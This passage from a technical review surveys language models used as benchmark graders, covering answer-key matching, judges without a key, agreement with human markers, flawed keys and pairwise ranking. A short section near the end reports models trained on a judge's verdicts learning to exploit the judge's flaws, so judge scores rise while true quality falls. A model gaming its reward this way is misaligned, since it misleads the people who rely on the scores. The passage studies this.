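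Feng and colleagues chose the numbers in the form after studying the errors of earlier graders. A different benchmark might reasonably give no credit to a response that lists several candidate answers, as the TREC guidelines do. The form lets readers see and change this choice, whereas a matcher with a one-line instruction may treat the same kind of response differently from one question to the next.

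### Agreement with human markers

Chandak and colleagues first tested matchers on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can check its answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered the hardest problems, and the program MATH-Verify marked each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers then measured how well each grader agreed with the program, using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement.

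A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, reached 0.98 with the answer key and 0.72 without it. DeepSeek V3 marked the same responses both times, so the key accounts for the difference. The key also mattered more than size, since the small matcher outperformed a model almost 400 times larger that had no key.

Mathematical answers are an easy case because most are short expressions. For answers in ordinary language, the researchers used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions on academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, with 198 difficult science questions. They removed the options, let models answer freely and used the correct option as the reference answer. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options (for example, "Which of the following is correct?"), so the researchers first had DeepSeek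 V3 rate whether each MMLU-Pro question made sense without them, and about 5,500 passed. They drew 800 of these and gave 200 to each of four models from different developers. All four models answered every GPQA-Diamond question, which produced 792 responses.

Two of the researchers independently marked the responses, using web searches and calculators. They allowed numbers to differ from the key by at most 1%. If a response and the key differed in detail, they accepted the response only if it contained everything in the key. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had a single correct answer. The final comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both researchers rated as meeting both criteria.

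On these questions, large matchers from DeepSeek and Meta agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, came close. Reference-free judges did worse on both benchmarks, and over 80% of the errors DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made in that role were wrong answers marked as correct. The ranking of the tested models stayed nearly the same whether the matcher was DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B.

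However, the human markers also had to grade by comparing responses with the key, because nobody is an expert in every subject that these benchmarks cover. Their experiment is good evidence that matchers compare answers as people do, but it barely tests whether the key is right. If a reference-free judge had disagreed with a wrong key, the researchers would have counted that as an error. The selection of questions also favours matchers, because it excluded questions with several correct answers. This removed many of the questions on law, psychology and history, so the results apply best to technical subjects.

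Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) report similar agreement on other material in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to mark short answers to mathematics, factual and reading-comprehension questions. Two people then marked 400 of the answers against the key without seeing the model's marks.

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
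|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Grader and first person | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Grader and second person | 96.2% | 0.93 |

The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which raises kappa. If 90% of a model's answers were correct, and the grader disagreed with the second person equally often on correct and incorrect answers, percent agreement would stay the same but kappa would fall from 0.93 to about 0.82. These figures are still high, which suggests that for short answers with a clear key, replacing a person with a matcher adds little more disagreement than replacing one person with another.

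### Whether a stronger matcher grades better

If matching is easy, a more capable model should have little advantage as a matcher. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The questions included short answers, essays and drawings, which the models described in words, and most earned partial credit. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it replies. These six configurations then graded all the answers.

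Lin added two artificial answer sheets, one empty and one with the official answers where the examiners had published them. Each of the six graders marked all eight sheets three times, which gave 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 grades.

The analysis divides the variation in scores into three parts. One comes from differences between the answers and another from some graders being more generous than others. The rest is residual variation, as when one grader likes a particular answer more than the others do. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share that comes from the answers:

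ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + residual variance)

An ICC of 1 means the score doesn't depend on who grades, and an ICC near 0 means it depends almost entirely on the grader or on chance.

Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores averaged over the three rounds, while differences between graders explained only 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna's own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but as a grader the model gave almost the same average score at every level of effort. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave scores close to those of the cheaper graders.

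Lin then took information away from the graders on 12 of the questions. The ICC was 0.880 with the official answers and detailed scoring criteria, and removing the criteria made no measurable difference (0.888). Removing the official answers as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised average scores by 0.074 of full marks. The graders still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions where they needed the key to check the answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their previous size.

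The experiment had no human raters, so it is better evidence that the graders were consistent than that they were correct. Six graders could all make the same mistake and still have a high ICC. The artificial sheets show that the graders got the two extremes right, since the empty sheet always scored zero and the sheet of official answers averaged 0.990. But the hard cases lie between those extremes, where Lin could compare the graders only with one another.

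A low ICC also does not always mean that graders disagree more. The ICC was only 0.466 on six questions, mostly essays, for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria. The gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer was no larger than on other questions with partial credit. But the answers all received similar marks, so disagreement between graders made up a larger share of the small total variation in marks. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly all responses are correct.

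### When the key is incomplete

Of 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop FactForm, a matcher that gave yes-or-no verdicts wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the key was incomplete. A matcher's rejections therefore deserve more suspicion than its acceptances, which are usually right.

The same pattern appeared in a later test on 998 new answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers that five systems gave to general-knowledge questions. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the key, and a third settled disagreements. By their verdicts, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

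The table shows how several graders did on the 384 answers that people could mark as correct or incorrect. Some graders give scores between 0 and 1, so the lenient error here is the average score given to incorrect answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct answers fall short of 1.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
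| Containment rule | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM, a small trained model | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Matcher, yes-or-no verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Matcher, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

An error rate of 0.198 on correct answers can lower a reported score considerably. At these error rates, if 70 of 100 responses are correct, the yes-or-no matcher would reject about 14 correct responses and accept about 1 wrong one, so it would report 57%. FactForm would report about 66%.

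FactForm does better because it looks for evidence when a response does not match the key. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, so the response can't influence which facts turn up. Another call to the model condenses the Wikipedia passages into the note. In earlier tests on 26 correct answers that EVOUNA's labels had rejected, graders with retrieved facts gave average scores of 0.645 to 0.780, while graders with only the key gave 0.291 to 0.339.

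FactForm accepts more wrong answers than the yes-or-no matcher, and its verdicts depend on what the search finds. It is also harder to establish whether an answer is true than whether it matches a key. The two people who looked up the facts reached a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.95 for the two who compared answers with a key for Chauhan and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Feng and colleagues included every answer on which FactForm and a matcher disagreed, and those were probably harder than average.

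A longer answer key is often the simpler remedy. Chandak and colleagues recommend listing several reference answers where a question has them, or writing questions with only one. Question writers for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were asked for single, indisputable answers that would not change over time. Neither remedy corrects mistakes in the key.

Some tasks have too many correct answers to list. If the task is to draw a network of points and lines that contains a loop, a program can check for the loop directly. Comparing each response with a reference network would be harder and would reject most correct responses. Chandak and colleagues also exclude translation, summarisation and proofs, which people can do well in many different ways. They did not test whether a model could gain credit by tailoring its responses to the matcher.

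### Specialist answers and differences between models

Language models can agree less with human graders when answers are longer and judging equivalence takes expertise, as in medicine. Belmadani and colleagues had five models each answer 100 French medical questions. A physician and five language models then each compared the 500 answers with the reference answers.

The published precision and recall figures imply that the physician accepted 150 of the answers. These figures can also be used to calculate each grader's errors and kappa.

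| Grader | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 102 | 76.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 84 | 76.2% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 46 | 66 | 77.6% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 99 | 42 | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 262 | 3 | 47.0% | 0.15 |

A grader that rejected every answer would agree with the physician 70% of the time, and even the best percentages here are only slightly higher. The models also err in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 rejected two thirds of the answers that the physician accepted, while Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, accepted almost everything. Switching a benchmark from one grader to the other would produce very different scores for the same answers.

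Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to reject acceptable answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama, which wrote more concisely than most of the other models. Such errors are worse than uniform strictness because they can change which model scores higher. Qwen3-Next-80B agreed with the physician best on answers from other Qwen models.

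It isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from grader error. One physician supplied nearly all the human verdicts, and a second checked only 10 of them and disagreed on one. The graders received a short instruction to decide whether the answers were equivalent. Two doctors could read that instruction differently if, say, a response names the right drug but omits the dose. Without more human verdicts, nobody can say how much agreement a good grader should reach on these questions.

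### How the wording of the prompt changes the grades

A few words in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Habibullah and colleagues tested this on a computer vision exam, using programs from 570 students that two people had independently marked out of 35 points. The two markers differed by 2.61 points on average, and the best model came within 1.64 points of their average mark. That comparison slightly favors the model, because an average of two marks is less erratic than either mark alone.

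The researchers then added three sentences to the start of the prompt. They told the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant and instructed it to give incomplete or faulty work the lowest defensible score, with no partial credit for any task that did not run correctly. They tried this on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For 14 of them, the average error was at least 8 points, which the researchers considered unusable. Three models gave nearly every student zero.

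Mistral-Small-24B still had an average error of 25 points when the prompt described the assistant as fair but kept the other two sentences, so the harsh tone was not the main cause. The ban on partial credit contradicted the rest of the prompt, which listed marks for each part of a task. On this exam, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became stricter under the same instructions but stayed within the usable range.

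On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh sentences made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had marked this exam too generously under the neutral prompt, so the extra strictness offset that error. A change that improves agreement on one set of answers can therefore reduce it on another.

Unlike answers to these exams, a response to a short factual question is usually right or wrong, so there is no partial credit to forbid. The effect may not be the same size for such questions, but similar contradictions are easy to write. For example, a prompt might tell the matcher to accept extra detail and also to reject anything that differs from the key. The most direct way to find such problems is to test the exact prompt on responses that people have marked, and the prompt should be tested again after any edit.

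Training can make a grader less sensitive to how its instructions are worded. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open-weight models on about 3,900 human-marked examples from the two exams. After training, harsh instructions changed the average error by at most 0.32 points.

### Small trained graders

A grader can also be a small model trained for the task. BEM, which Bulian and colleagues trained on human verdicts about SQuAD answers, was an early example, but it accepted far too many wrong answers in the EVOUNA comparison above. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a newer one, BERT-as-a-Judge, which has 210 million parameters. It reads the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns a probability that the response is correct.

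It was trained on about a million responses from 36 models to multiple-choice, reading-comprehension and mathematics questions. That was too many for people to grade, so a larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, graded them. Eleven people checked a sample and agreed with its grades 97.5% of the time.

On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the small grader did about as well as general-purpose models up to 70 times its size. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agree with Nemotron's for reading comprehension. The pattern rule counts the words that the text after "Final answer:" shares with the key.

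| Question set | In the training data? | Pattern rule | BERT-as-a-Judge | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 75.6% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| CoQA | No | 67.0% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| DROP | No | 77.0% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The small grader beats both larger models on the two sets used to train it, but Gemma 3 12B does better on the other two. The comparison also favours the small grader because Nemotron supplied both the training and test verdicts. If Nemotron makes a systematic mistake, the small grader can learn it and be scored as correct, while Gemma is marked down for giving the right verdict. The human check limits how common such mistakes can be overall, but a 2.5% disagreement is large enough to matter when two graders are only a point or two apart.

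Accuracy also depends on the type of response used in training. A version trained only on responses with a fixed final line correctly graded 84.3% of free-form reading-comprehension responses, compared with 91.6% for a version trained on free-form ones. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy on reading comprehension from 89.2% to 84.2% but barely changed accuracy on the other tasks.

Training on very little data brings smaller benefits. Belmadani and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 184 medical examples, and its agreement with the physician rose from 47.0% to 71.4%. Most of the gain came from rejecting more answers, and the result is only slightly above the 70% that a grader would reach by rejecting every answer.

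BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per response on an ordinary laptop processor, so it could mark 10,000 responses in a little over half an hour. The savings are modest for a benchmark that runs only occasionally. When Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models, most of it came from producing the responses, and matching added little even with a large matcher. A small trained grader makes more sense for a team that marks very large numbers of similar responses and can check the grader on a sample of them. A general-purpose matcher needs no training data and is easier to adapt to a new kind of question.

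## Grading with a language model that has no answer key

A reference-free judge is useful when nobody has written an answer key, but it must supply the right answer itself. A judge that can't name the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has little basis for rejecting "George Eliot".

### The judge as a solver

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this difficulty. The judge works out its own answer and accepts a response only if the two agree. Let c be the judge's competence, the probability that its own answer is right, and r the probability that its answer matches an incorrect response.

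Suppose the judge compares one correct and one incorrect response to the same question:

1. With probability c, its own answer is right, so it accepts the correct response and rejects the incorrect one.
2. With probability r, its own answer is the same as the incorrect response, so it prefers that response.
3. With probability 1 − c − r, its own answer matches neither. It rejects both and can only guess which is better, so it picks the correct one half the time.

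The probability that the judge ranks the correct response higher is therefore:

c + (1 − c − r) / 2 = (1 + c − r) / 2

Statisticians call this ranking probability the AUC. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The value of r depends on how many answers are possible. If a question has k options and the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, r is (1 − c) / (k − 1). With four options and a judge whose competence c is 0.4, r is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, and the ranking probability is 0.60. In free text, two models that err independently rarely give the same wrong answer, so r is close to 0 and the ranking probability rises to 0.70.

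With four options, a competence of 0.25 gives exactly 0.5, so a judge that answers no better than a guesser can't grade any better than one either. A judge needs competence above that level, but that alone isn't enough, because r rises when the judge and the tested model tend to make the same mistakes.

The model is less convincing about the direction of the errors. Most of the errors that Chandak and colleagues found in reference-free judges were lenient, whereas the model predicts that a judge that doesn't know the answer will reject nearly everything. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, similarly found that scores cluster near the top of the scale, and also that they change from run to run.

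When judges don't know the answer, the formula can't distinguish one that accepts every response from one that rejects every response, because both separate right from wrong equally well. But their accuracy estimates can differ widely. If 70 of 100 free-text responses are correct and both judges have a competence of 0.4, the measured accuracy is 28% with the judge that rejects when unsure and 88% with the one that accepts.

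### Testing the model

Chen and colleagues tested their formula with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, as judges of Haiku's answers. They measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself.

A judge can appear to be good at telling correct responses from incorrect ones without reading them. Easy questions get more correct responses, so a judge that gives high scores whenever a question looks easy will, on average, score correct responses higher. To remove this effect, the researchers compared responses only with others to the same question where possible. On factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's ranking probability from 0.855 to 0.735.

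| Task | Judge | Competence | Predicted maximum | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

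The formula predicts a maximum because random noise and shared mistakes can only lower the result. Haiku exceeds this maximum on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That test used only one response per question, so the easy-question effect may have inflated Haiku's result.

Staying below a maximum is weak evidence, since a useless judge would also stay below it. The mathematics result is more informative. Sonnet scored little better than the 20% expected from guessing, and its grading was no better than chance, as the model predicts. Four judges from other developers showed the same contrast, with ranking probabilities of 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. But one of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, answered 42% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and still graded at chance (0.47).

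A published benchmark score can make a judge look more competent than it is. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% when the researchers excluded questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those questions as failures. It scored 54.7% on similar but newer questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training. The predicted maximum is 0.89 for an accuracy of 84.0% and 0.70 for an accuracy of 54.7%.

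### Finance questions marked by experts

Chen and colleagues used tasks with answers that can be checked automatically. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested a similar idea on longer answers that people graded. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

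Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 responses, 960 of them about finance. Three people marked each response against the worked solution and counted it as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then served as judges. In single grading, a judge marked one response as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose between two responses, only one of which the experts had accepted. The researchers tested each judge with no key, with its own answer as the key, and with the human-written key. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could look separately at the questions each judge had failed. The table gives Cohen's kappa between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the experts.

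| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No key | Own answer as key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

In pairwise grading without a key, GPT-4o did fairly well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. The other four judges showed the same pattern, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it had failed (−0.08). Rewording the instructions for single grading made no meaningful difference.

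A common way to try to improve grading is to have the judge write its own answer first. This helped GPT-4o when its answer was right, but when its answer was wrong, pairwise kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit in those cases.

A good key also made up for a weaker judge. In single grading across all questions, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human keys, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without a key.

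Question difficulty can't be the main explanation for the lower agreement, because agreement was high on the same questions once GPT-4o had the human key. Still, the questions GPT-4o failed are probably harder than average, and responses to them could be harder for anyone to mark. As in Chandak and colleagues' study, the human markers also used the key, and they were told to treat it as correct even if they noticed an error. The results therefore show that a verified key fixes most of the problem, but not how well a judge would do with an unverified one.

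### What happens when the key is wrong

MT-Bench shows how easily an unverified answer key can be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they reviewed had either a wrong answer or invalid reasoning behind a right one. In one, a sign error gives an area of 0 for a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), when the correct area is 3.

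The researchers measured the damage by giving the judges several kinds of answer key for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The kappas below combine all five judges.

| Key given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to contain a mistake | 0.21 |

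A plausible but wrong key did far more harm than an irrelevant one, mainly because judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with it. The result for confirmed GPT-4o answers suggests that benchmarks could be built more cheaply by having a model draft the keys and people check them.

School physics exams give a similar result. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the official solution reduced GPT-5.2's average marking error from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks. Every model marked less accurately with a deliberately false solution than with no solution. Some correct student answers received almost no marks.

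Judges don't always follow a wrong answer key, though. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect names or terms and told judges to grade by them, so a response that matched the false key counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

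| Judge | Original key | False key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Accuracy fell especially sharply on responses that matched the false key, which judges often marked wrong. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself treated as correct, so the judges could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the key when the two conflicted. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. GPT-5 mostly followed the key, so newer judges may be more reliable in this respect.

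These findings are compatible if a judge overrules a key only when it is confident that the key is wrong. A false answer to a simple science question contradicts something the judge has learned, whereas refuting a physics solution takes work. GPT-4o also sometimes overruled the edited keys in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, including one in which the definitions of two retirement products had been swapped.

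Overruling the answer key gives correct responses credit when the key contains an error, but penalises them when the key is more recent than the judge's training data.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The assumption that a judge must be able to solve what it grades is clearly false for some tasks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their model to questions that have a single answer and that the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. A judge might also catch an error with a quick check, such as whether an answer has the right units.

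Long solutions give a judge more to check. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that solving a problem requires a model to find a whole chain of consistent steps, while checking a solution only requires it to confirm that each step follows. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Each model consistently checked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

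That comparison sets a low bar. If a model approved every step without reading it, the share of steps it judged correctly would equal the share that were correct. Beating that level shows that the models detected some errors, but not that they were reliable. Lin's graders could still mark a mathematics question without the official answer if they were able to solve it, but that doesn't establish whether models are reliable graders either.

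Answers to factual questions usually contain no steps to check. If a response names "Eric Arthur Blair" as the author, nothing in it helps a judge that has never encountered the name. But recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this from the computational case and compares it to picking a name from a list instead of remembering it. A judge might fail to produce "Orwell" but still recognise the name as correct when a response contains it.

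The competence that matters for grading may therefore be higher than a judge's score on the questions. Chen and colleagues inferred a competence of 69.1% from Haiku's grading on GPQA-Diamond, although it correctly answered only 54.0% of those questions and 35.3% of the newer ones. They could not tell how much of the gap came from recognition and how much from the easy-question effect.

A model's ability to recognize a valid answer doesn't help when it has to write the answer key in advance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that when models list acceptable answers, they mostly err by leaving out valid ones. These omissions are difficult to spot in review because everything on the list may be correct. A model-written key can therefore cause a grader to reject valid answers that the same model might have accepted by looking at each response directly.

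### Rankings can be right when verdicts are wrong

Many comparisons of models only need to establish which model is better. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether judges without a key can do this by turning five benchmarks into free-text tests. A judge saw two models' answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The researchers then combined the choices with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength θ such that:

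P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θj − θi))

They compared the resulting ranking with one based on accuracy against the answer keys. With OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. Direct verdicts from the same judge did slightly better on those four, so comparisons had no advantage where the judge could answer many of the questions.

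The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of obscure factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly. The table shows the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order. Random ordering would get 50% wrong on average.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairwise comparisons | Direct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
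| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Pairwise comparison worked better than direct verdicts for three of the four weak judges, although phi-4's ranking was poor with both methods. The strong judge did better with direct verdicts.

A judge's errors can make scores badly wrong and still leave the ranking correct, provided that they affect all models in the same way. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 80% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 87%, and one with a true accuracy of 40% will score 84%. The ranking is correct, but the scores are 17 and 44 percentage points too high.

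This also explains the exception in the table. Gemma accepted 91.3% of all attempted answers, so its individual verdicts were not very informative. But it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate. Those few rejections were enough to rank the models fairly well.

Comparisons have the advantage that general leniency cancels out, since the judge has to prefer one answer even if it would have accepted both. Many weak preferences can then add up to a clear result. Suppose two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂. When exactly one of them is right, the judge prefers the correct answer with probability q, and otherwise it picks at random. The first model's expected share of wins is:

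0.5 + (p₁ − p₂) × (q − 0.5)

If q is 0.70, the ranking probability from the earlier free-text example, a model with 70% accuracy should win 56% of comparisons against one with 40%. Over 500 questions with independent errors, it would win a majority more than 99% of the time. Against a model with 60% accuracy, it should win only 52% of comparisons, and it would win a majority about 80% of the time over the same number of questions. Weak judges can therefore separate models that differ widely in accuracy, but they need far more questions to separate close ones. Remeli and Hardt's main results leave out models within one percentage point of each other. On the one benchmark where they included such models, the ranking became only slightly less accurate.

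Judges don't choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong, as they were in almost 58% of the comparisons. From those pairs alone, the researchers could recover much of the models' accuracy ranking. One reason is that less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving an answer, which made judges less likely to choose their answers. When the researchers added such repetition to one answer in a pair, the judge's probability of choosing it fell from 0.65 to 0.29.

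A ranking that relies partly on tidy presentation could fail if developers trained models to win comparisons. Remeli and Hardt did not test this. Their method also can't show whether the best model is any good, because it measures models only against one another.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Graders without an answer key often have a rubric, a description of what earns each score. The research organisation RAND compared five ways of using one. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested these methods:

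- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one step.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element separately, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides a general rubric into weighted criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that work well on artificial examples.

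They compared the scores with experts' marks on school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a fraction of the scoring scale.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
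| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | Not tested | Not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The simplest method was best or close to best on every task. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted its artificial examples too closely and that longer rubrics added noise. Separate checks did help some smaller models, for example reducing the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

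The single-rubric method had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders. Much of that difference is probably due to the models used, since the baselines were an older grader and a very small version of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also graded the essays and biology answers at least as well as people without specialist training, at less than a thousandth of the cost, but each comparison included only three people.

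These results provide little evidence about whether a judge can grade answers that depend on facts it doesn't know. The biology rubric lists what each answer should contain, so it is similar to an answer key, and marking an essay doesn't require a single correct answer. The study mainly shows that elaborate grading procedures need testing before anyone assumes they improve on a plain rubric.

### When verdicts select or train models

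A judge's errors have further consequences when its verdicts decide which changes a system keeps. Chen and colleagues studied software that improves a model's written instructions. The software proposes an edit, tests it on a set of questions and keeps it only if the score rises. The score normally comes from an answer key, but the researchers replaced it with a judge's score or a random decision. They then used the key to measure how good the final instructions were.

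Before each run, the researchers checked whether the judge could separate correct from incorrect responses better than chance. A judge passed if the margin of error around its ranking probability was entirely above 0.5.

| Task | What decides | Final accuracy | Harmful edits accepted | Helpful edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
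| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random choice | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

On mathematics, the judge did worse than random choice. Its ranking probability was 0.425, so it tended to prefer incorrect responses, and each round of selection could reinforce that preference. On factual questions, the judge that passed the check accepted no harmful edits but rejected many helpful ones. Final accuracy with this judge was no better than with random choice, so the check predicted the kind of error the judge would make but not whether using it would help. Each result averages only two or three runs, too few to estimate the size of these effects.

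The outcome also depends on how many of the proposed edits are helpful. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed edits help and 80 do harm, and that a judge accepts two thirds of the helpful edits and one third of the harmful ones. It will keep about 13 helpful edits and 27 harmful ones, even though it accepts helpful edits at twice the rate.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with ordinary judges received steadily higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a separate judge used as the gold standard began to fall.

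*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when a model learns to exploit a judge's flaws, a trick tied to one particular answer stays within the training questions, while a trick tied to the form of an answer carries over to new ones. For example, a model learns nothing it can use elsewhere from a judge that wrongly accepts "Aldous Huxley" for one question, but it does from a judge that accepts any confident explanation. If several judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse to answer, and combining the judges into a panel did not prevent this.

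The same work also tested rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, which requires neither an answer key nor a judge. This worked as well as training with an answer key and avoided the flaws that a model picks up from a judge.

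## When the grader shares the model's mistakes or favours its answers

A judge can give high marks to its own model's answers without favouring them. Studies of model graders have often confused three causes of this pattern:

1. The judge and the tested model make the same mistake, a *shared error*. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The judge also takes Sydney to be the capital, so it accepts the answer, as it would from any other model.
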